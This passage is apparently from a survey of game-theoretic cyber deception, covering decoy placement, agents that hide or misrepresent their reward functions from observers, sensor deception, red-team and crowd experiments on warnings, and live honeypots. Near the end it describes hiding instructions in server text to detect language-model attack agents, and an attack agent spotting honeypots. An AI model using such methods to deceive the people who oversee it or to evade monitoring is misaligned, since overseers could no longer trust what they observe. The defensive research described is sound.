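One test used a small network with a target worth 1, two places for decoys and a budget of 3. With no apparent reward at the decoys, the attacker reached the target 60 per cent of the time, and the defender's score was 0.149. Ma and colleagues describe this score as the probability that the attacker reaches a decoy, although their formula can give less weight to later arrivals. The best plans raised the score to about 0.65. Under the plan for an erratic attacker, the attacker reached the target 9 per cent of the time.

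The next table shows what happens when the defender prepares for the wrong kind of attacker.

| Defender's score | Small network | Grid of 36 cells | Grid of 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a perfect attacker, perfect attacker | 0.654 | 0.433 | 0.476 |
| Plan for a perfect attacker, erratic attacker | 0.444 | 0.321 | 0.469 |
| Plan for an erratic attacker, perfect attacker | 0.654 | 0.431 | 0.476 |
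| Plan for an erratic attacker, erratic attacker | 0.653 | 0.388 | 0.472 |

In the small network, the plan designed for a perfect attacker gave one decoy an apparent reward of 1.218 and the other nothing, and left more than half of the budget unspent. The reward was just enough to make the decoy a perfect attacker's best choice, but an erratic attacker who reached the last fork still chose the real target almost half the time. The plan designed for an erratic attacker gave each decoy 1.313 and worked as well as the first plan against a perfect attacker, so the defender had no reason to assume the attacker would plan perfectly. On the larger grid, the choice of plan hardly mattered.

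The decoys' locations mattered more than the plan. On the smaller grid, moving both decoys raised the score against an erratic attacker from 0.388 to 0.699, while keeping them in place and making some of the attacker's moves look costly raised it only to 0.394.

### Hiding what an agent wants

An opponent can also use inverse reinforcement learning to find out what the defender values. For example, poachers may watch where rangers patrol and infer where the animals are. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses this case to explain why an agent might hide its rewards. One earlier method makes the agent's behaviour as random as possible while keeping its average reward above a chosen minimum.

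Suppose a ranger can visit three sites, A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 0 to her. She would do best to visit A every time, but she accepts an average of 2 to keep the values secret. The table gives three ways to reach that average.

| Site | True value | As random as possible | Always B | A and C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 43.6% | 0% | 66.7% |
| B | 2 | 34.6% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 21.8% | 0% | 33.3% |

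The first pattern reveals the sites' values. A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the chance of a choice is proportional to e raised to its reward, so a poacher can infer differences in value by comparing the logarithms of the frequencies. These differ by 0.23 between A and B and by 0.46 between B and C. He learns the order of the sites and that the gap in value between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. A lower floor would make the frequencies more equal, but the order and the ratio of the gaps would stay the same. Chirra and colleagues prove more generally that an observer who knows the agent's exact frequencies recovers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, however low the floor, unless the agent acts completely at random.

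The other two patterns mislead him. If the ranger always visits B, he concludes that B is the best site. If she visits only A and C, he concludes that C is better than B, although C is worthless.

Chirra and colleagues' own method misleads observers in this way. It gives the agent an "anti-reward" for doing what its best policy would avoid, and the agent earns as much anti-reward as it can without letting its true average reward fall below the floor. The user therefore decides in advance how much reward to give up. The next table shows results for the version of the anti-reward based on the agent's whole path. It gives the average correlation between the true rewards and those an observer recovered from the agent's exact frequencies, so lower figures mean better secrecy.

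| Test problem | Random behaviour | Misleading behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated problems | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Frozen lake, 25 cells | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Four rooms, 81 cells | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Switching network configurations | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Chirra and colleagues state that their method did better in every environment, but on this measure random behaviour hid the rewards better in the network problem. In a separate comparison, a third approach, which adds noise during learning, hid the rewards almost as well as the misleading behaviour, but the agent's loss of reward varied widely and the user couldn't set a limit on it.

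### Decoy agents

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three aims for an agent under observation. In diversionary deception, the agent wants the observer to draw any false conclusion about its goals, while in targeted deception it wants the observer to draw a particular one. In equivocal deception, it wants the observer to find a true and a false goal equally likely.

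For the first aim, the agent maximises

reward + β × (squared difference from its honest behaviour),

where behaviour means how often it takes each action in each state, and β sets the importance of deception. For the second, it subtracts a penalty for differing from a chosen false pattern, and for the third, a penalty for visiting the real and false goals unequally often. These formulas also limit the loss of reward. In the first one, honest behaviour is always an option and has a difference of zero, so the agent will give up at most β times the squared difference.

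Kim and colleagues tested the three aims on a simulated network of five agents, each of which could wait, defend itself or reset. In the tests below, one agent was real and the others were decoys. An observer watched the agents, inferred their rewards and attacked the one that seemed most important. The table shows the observer's results over 100 runs using a neural network, one of three inference methods.

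| Aim | Attacks on the real agent without deception | With deception | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary (β = 0.4) | 100 | 0 | At least 98% |
| Targeted (β = 0.02) | 99 | 0 | At least 99.9% |
| Equivocal (β = 50) | 99 | 36 | At least 99.9% |

More weight on deception did not always help. When β was 0.9, the observer found the real agent in 42 runs under the diversionary policy, more than the 20 expected from guessing.

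The loss of reward is small largely because of how Kim and colleagues set up the test. Each decoy earned 1 per cent as much as a real agent for the same behaviour, so the four decoys together contributed about 4 per cent of the total. They could behave oddly with almost no loss of reward while the real agent went on working. An agent without decoys has to change its own behaviour, as the ranger does when she gives up a third of her reward.

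### False observations

A defender can also mislead an attacker about the attacker's own location. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) describes an intruding robot that uses coloured beacons to find its way to a protected area. Before the robot sets out, the defender can change what some of the beacons show so that the robot goes to a guard tower instead. Each change has a cost, which may include the risk to authorised users of the beacons, and the total cost must stay within a budget.

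The model is a partially observable MDP, in which the robot receives only clues to its position. A fixed controller chooses the robot's next action from the latest clue and a small memory, and the defender knows this controller. If the robot goes east at red beacons and north at blue ones, the defender can send it north from a red beacon by changing that beacon to blue, without changing the robot's goal.

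To use false rewards, which change what the attacker thinks a place is worth, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. False observations change which place he thinks he has reached. They can work even if he places no value on the decoy, but the defender has to know how he reacts to what he sees.

Choosing which beacons to change is NP-hard. Suppose the robot passes one of three beacons on each journey, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and changing the one it passes sends it to the guard tower. The changes cost 3, 2 and 2, and the budget is 4. The defender should change the second and third beacons, which diverts the robot on 60 per cent of journeys, rather than the first, which diverts it on 40 per cent. With many beacons, this becomes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, which Rahmani and colleagues use to prove that their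 problem is NP-hard. They solve it with a form of linear programming that allows yes-or-no choices. They add that the same calculation can show where a malicious agent might tamper with a system's sensors to steer it into danger.

### When the attacker suspects a trick

These methods are all designed for an opponent who believes the false information. In the three-machine example, suppose the intruder thinks there is a probability d that X is a worthless decoy. When X looks worth 15, he tries for it only if 0.5 × 15 × (1 − d) is more than 6, so the bait fails once d exceeds 20 per cent. Making X look more valuable would overcome a fixed suspicion, but a machine that looks too valuable can itself raise suspicion, as in Píbil and colleagues' honeypot game. If he knows that the defender always makes her decoy look best, he will go for the server, as he would have done without any decoys.

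Kim and colleagues leave the case of an observer who expects deception to future work. Chirra and colleagues tried two simple methods for such an observer. In both, the observer divides the agent's most visited states into clusters and tries to explain only one cluster. One method picks the cluster at random, and the other picks the one the agent visits most. Both recovered the rewards less well than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

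An observer who knew exactly how the agent deceives could infer more by looking for all the rewards that would have led it to behave as it did, much as Banihashem and colleagues' defence does with poisoned rewards. If a poacher sees the ranger always visiting B and knows that she gives up a third of the best possible value, he can tell that some other site is better, but not whether it is A or C.

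## Do real attackers behave as the models predict?

Most of the tests described so far used simulated attackers, which behave the way their programmers assume attackers would. Experiments with people and records from honeypots on the open internet show how closely real attackers resemble the simulated ones.

### Professional testers in a network with decoys

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the design of an experiment with more than 130 red teamers, professionals who have permission to attack organisations' networks to find weaknesses. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of the 139 participants.

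Each participant spent a day alone attacking a copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. About half of the copies also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines do but could not be broken into. The researchers told about half of the participants that there might be deception on the network. They assigned each person to one of the four resulting groups at random.

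| Result | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful break-ins reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines, average | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Minutes before first contact with a decoy, average | – | – | 21 | 12 |
| People who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

(EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and the researchers left several machines open to it.)

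The placement model predicts that an attacker's expected gain per attack falls by half if each real machine has one decoy that he can't tell from it. EternalBlue alerts on real machines did fall by about half, from 3.89 without decoys to 1.88 with them. Successful break-ins fell by more than half, although the paper's combined average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups doesn't fit their separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9. Of the commands that included a machine's address, 52 per cent contained a decoy's address, about what random choice would produce. Thirteen people stole valuable files from the network without decoys and six from the network with them. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant.

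The decoys were also good alarms. Everyone who faced them set one off before reporting a break-in on a real machine.

A true warning can't make a perfectly rational attacker do worse on average, since he could ignore it. Yet the participants who faced decoys and knew there might be deception made the least progress on several measures. They aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys as the uninformed group did (3.4 against 1.7). One reported wasting a lot of time looking for the deception. This participant was the only one to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for decoys.

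Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. This contradicts the hypergame example, in which the defender benefits from the intruder's ignorance. But the warning given to participants was vague, and they had no fixed payoffs, so some may have counted finding the deception as a success. On the network without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, although one participant described it as "filled with deception".

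The experiment could not test deterrence, because the participants had agreed to attack all day and risked no punishment. Most said their usual assignments lasted a week or more. The paper also makes many comparisons and leaves out pairwise differences that were not significant, so some of the differences it reports may be due to chance.

*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested deception inside individual computers rather than extra decoy machines. The deception prevented participants from completing a particular data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

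*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) scores the participants in both experiments on traits such as belief and scepticism, and simulates how likely they are to engage with a deception. For the Tularosa participants who faced deception, it raises scepticism from 0.4 to 0.6 if they had received the warning. It also raises their experience from 0.6 to 0.7, although participants were assigned at random and there is no reason to expect the warned group to be more experienced. Because the scores were chosen to describe the experiments, the simulation isn't an independent test of them.

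### Warnings that people ignored

The Tularosa participants had no stated payoffs, so nobody can calculate what they should have done. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021), Cranford, Tambe and colleagues avoided this problem with a game in which players saw the payoffs and earned two cents a point. They analysed 290 players from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

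Each player took the role of an employee trying to steal data from one of six computers. Two security analysts each watched one computer. The screen showed every computer's reward, penalty and probability of being watched. After choosing a computer, the player might see a warning that an analyst was watching it, and then had to either attack or withdraw and earn nothing.

The warnings followed the persuasion scheme from the air-marshal example. A warning always appeared when an analyst was watching. When nobody was watching, it appeared with probability

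(penalty × m) / (reward × (1 − m)),

where m is the probability that an analyst is watching. One computer had a reward and a penalty of 5, and an analyst watched it 36 per cent of the time. It therefore showed a false warning on 0.36/0.64 = 56 per cent of the occasions when nobody was watching. Half of all its warnings were true, so attacking after one earned zero on average.

| Condition | Predicted rate of attack | Observed rate |
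|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 100% | 98.4% |
| Warnings | 33% | 79.4% |
| Warnings that stated how often they were false | 33% | 81.1% |

The warnings reduced attacks, but by much less than predicted. If players always attacked when they saw no warning, they must also have attacked after roughly 70 per cent of warnings. Players who saw the rate of false warnings attacked about as often as those who didn't, so not knowing the odds can't explain this.

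But the players lost nothing on average by ignoring the warnings. The prediction of 33 per cent assumes that someone who gains equally from attacking and withdrawing will withdraw, and this assumption failed. A defender could avoid relying on that assumption by giving fewer false warnings. If the computer in the example showed a warning on only 40 per cent of unwatched occasions, attacking after a warning would lose 0.84 on average. None of the three conditions tested this, so the experiment can't show whether people would heed warnings if ignoring them led to an average loss.

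### A model based on memory

To explain the gap, Cranford and colleagues built a model in which a player judges an attack by remembering similar ones. Each memory records the situation, the decision and the points earned. Recent, frequent and similar experiences carry more weight, and the player attacks if the weighted average of the points is above zero.

The strength of a memory is

A = ln Σ t^(−0.5) + similarity + noise,

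where t is the time since each occurrence of the experience. The weight of the memory is proportional to e^A. Suppose a player remembers two attacks made after warnings, a gain of 5 one minute ago and a loss of 5 four minutes ago. If the memories are equally similar to the present case and there is no noise, their weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/√4, or 2 to 1. The expected result is (2/3) × 5 − (1/3) × 5 = 1.7, so the player attacks. With the two results in the opposite order, the player would withdraw.

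The model also stores its expectations as memories, so an early success can keep encouraging attacks. Cranford and colleagues link this kind of memory to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

They report that 1,000 simulated players in each condition reproduced people's decisions accurately. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because they had simplified an earlier version of the model to match human behaviour better. They also gave each simulated player an initial memory of earning 5 by attacking after a warning, though later experience soon outweighed it. Cranford (2020) proposes using the model to track each attacker's experience and adapt the warnings to it. A defender could do this only if she had seen most of that experience.

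### Quantal response

A simpler alternative to perfect rationality is quantal response, the rule that Ma and colleagues' erratic attacker followed. A player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(v/τ), where v is its expected payoff, so better actions are more likely but not certain. As τ approaches zero, the player always takes the best action, and when τ is very large, the choice is almost random. (The cognitive model's weights have a similar form, but they apply to memories rather than actions.)

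In the insider game, after a warning, attacking and withdrawing are both worth zero, so quantal response predicts that players will attack half the time in that situation, whatever τ is. If players nearly always attack when there is no warning, the overall attack rate should be about 33 + 67/2 = 67 per cent. This is an illustrative calculation, not a published fit. It is much closer to the observed 79 per cent than the prediction from perfect rationality, but still too low. Some players may have found attacking more interesting than doing nothing.

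Quantal response also changes the advice about honeypots. The next table uses the earlier network with nine real machines, where the attacker gains 10 from a real machine and loses 30 on a honeypot, with τ set to 5 for illustration.

| Honeypots | Average payoff per attack | Perfectly rational attacker | Erratic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | Always attacks | Attacks 63% of the time |
| 3 | 0 | Indifferent | 50% |
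| 4 | −2.3 | Never attacks | 39% |
| 8 | −8.8 | Never attacks | 15% |

The fourth honeypot, which stopped every attack in the original model, now prevents only some. Adding more still helps, so a defender who expects erratic attackers may want to exceed the threshold.

### What live honeypots record

Honeypots on the internet attract attackers with motives of their own. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four honeypots that imitated servers for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. In 84 days, from June to September 2026, the honeypots recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

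Most of this traffic came from automated programs looking for servers and listing their models, and 79 per cent of requests were only for information about the service or its models. A few visitors tried to install software for mining cryptocurrency or to read password files. Many others sent trivial questions, such as 7 times 8. Elzer and colleagues think these were probably meant to check whether the server worked or which model it ran. A decoy with no model behind it could fail such a test, so two of the honeypots could do simple sums and keep track of a visitor's earlier requests.

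The two better imitations drew about as many addresses as the two basic ones (1,859 against 1,799), and visitors were slightly more likely to return to them (69 against 63 per cent). The higher return rate weakly supports the assumption in Huang and Zhu's engagement model that more interaction holds an intruder longer. But returning visitors stayed in contact with the better imitations for an average of 6 days, compared with 8.1 for the basic ones.

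In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) looked for attackers that were language-model agents. They hid instructions, such as an order to type a meaningless command, in the text that a fake server showed to visitors. Ordinary attack programs should ignore this text, while people may follow it but need several seconds to read and type. A visitor who obeys within about 1.7 seconds is therefore probably an agent.

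In about three months, the system recorded 8,130,731 attempts and found eight potential agents, or about one in a million. Of the two described, one answered in a median of 1.7 seconds, but the other often took more than ten and was probably a person. The method also misses any agent that ignores the hidden instructions. The count dates from January 2025, so it is weak evidence of how common such attackers are now. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026) mentions the agents and "over eight million attempts" together, so a reader could wrongly take all the attempts to be the work of agents.

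How much an agent knows about honeypots may matter more than how common agents are. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attack agent recognised open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions listed specific clues, and in 19 per cent without them. Suppose this agent never mistakes a real machine for a honeypot, gains 10 from attacking a real machine and loses 30 from attacking a honeypot. With nine real machines, the defender would need four honeypots to deter the agent without the clues, and more than 100 to deter it with them. The Tularosa participants were told only that there might be deception, not how to recognise a decoy.

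Live honeypots can't measure deterrence, because an attacker who stays away leaves no record. Their automated visitors show little sign of weighing the chance of a trap, so they resemble the models' naive attacker more than the powerful one.

### Payoffs from risk data

In the laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs, but real attackers' payoffs are unknown. Hossain and Calboreanu's complaint that modellers choose them arbitrarily therefore affects every attempt to apply the games. Their remedy starts with the standard scores for software weaknesses, which they turn into a probability that an attack succeeds:

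P = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI / 3.887.

The four factors rate how remotely an attacker can strike, how easy the attack is, whether it requires an account and whether it requires a victim's help. The divisor is the highest possible score. Hossain and Calboreanu obtain 73.9 per cent for the attack on MGM Resorts, which began with a call to the help desk, and say that the attacker needed neither an account nor a victim's help. The formula does not produce that figure with the standard values for a remote attack of this kind, which give 100 per cent if the attack is easy and 57 per cent if it is hard.

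They combine this probability with estimates of how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, and simulate an expected loss of $92.6 million a year. They estimate that isolating the network would cost $15 million. To illustrate, a simple comparison of these figures implies that the defender should isolate the network once she thinks an attack is more than 16 per cent likely (15/92.6). The same arithmetic gives a threshold of 12 per cent if an attack were certain to succeed, and 21 per cent if its probability of success were 57 per cent. The method makes the defender's assumptions easier to check, but doesn't show that they are correct.

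### Measuring only the defender's costs

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose judging a deception by the ratio of the attacker's effort it uses up to what the defender spends on it. They measure this effort as a weighted average of the time the attacker spends, the commands he types, his return visits and the complexity of the files he uploads.

The evaluator chooses the weights, so the problem of arbitrary numbers returns. Suppose one decoy scores 1 for time and 0.4 for commands, and another scores 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, the second decoy uses up more effort (0.75 against 0.7). If time counts for 70 per cent, the first uses up more (0.82 against 0.65). Cantelli-Forti and colleagues therefore recommend using the ratio only to rank designs under the same weights.

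They tested a honeypot that answers common commands with ordinary software and passes the rest to a language model. Its average session used 4,855 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), 63 per cent fewer than the roughly 13,134 used by a design that relied much more heavily on the model. They achieved this by storing earlier answers, shortening the model's instructions and sending it fewer commands. An ordinary honeypot uses no tokens, but it is easier for attackers to recognise.

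They did not measure the attacker's effort, so nobody knows whether the ratio improved by as much. If tokens made up a fifth of the defender's total costs, saving 63 per cent of them would raise the ratio by 14 per cent, provided attackers stayed as long as before. When the attacker is a program, researchers can measure its effort. In the Penn State experiment, they recorded what a language-model agent spent on honeypots.

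### Which predictions have been tested

| Prediction | Result in these studies |
|---|---|
| Attackers waste effort on decoys that look like real machines | Held |
| Partly false warnings reduce attacks | Held, but the effect was much smaller than predicted |
| An attacker who is indifferent withdraws | Failed |
| A true warning about deception doesn't harm an attacker | Doubtful, since warned testers did worse on some measures |
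| Attacks stop when honeypots pass a certain share | Not tested |
| Imperfect tests for honeypots can help both sides | Not tested |
| There is a best time to eject an intruder or change a configuration | Tested only in simulations |

The honeypot threshold would be the easiest untested prediction to check. Researchers could give players fixed payoffs of 10 and 30, show different groups networks with between 10 and 50 per cent honeypots, and count the attacks. Perfectly rational players would stop attacking at 25 per cent, whereas under quantal response attacks would decline gradually. The timing predictions would be harder to test because researchers would also have to put a value on what the defender learned from each intruder.
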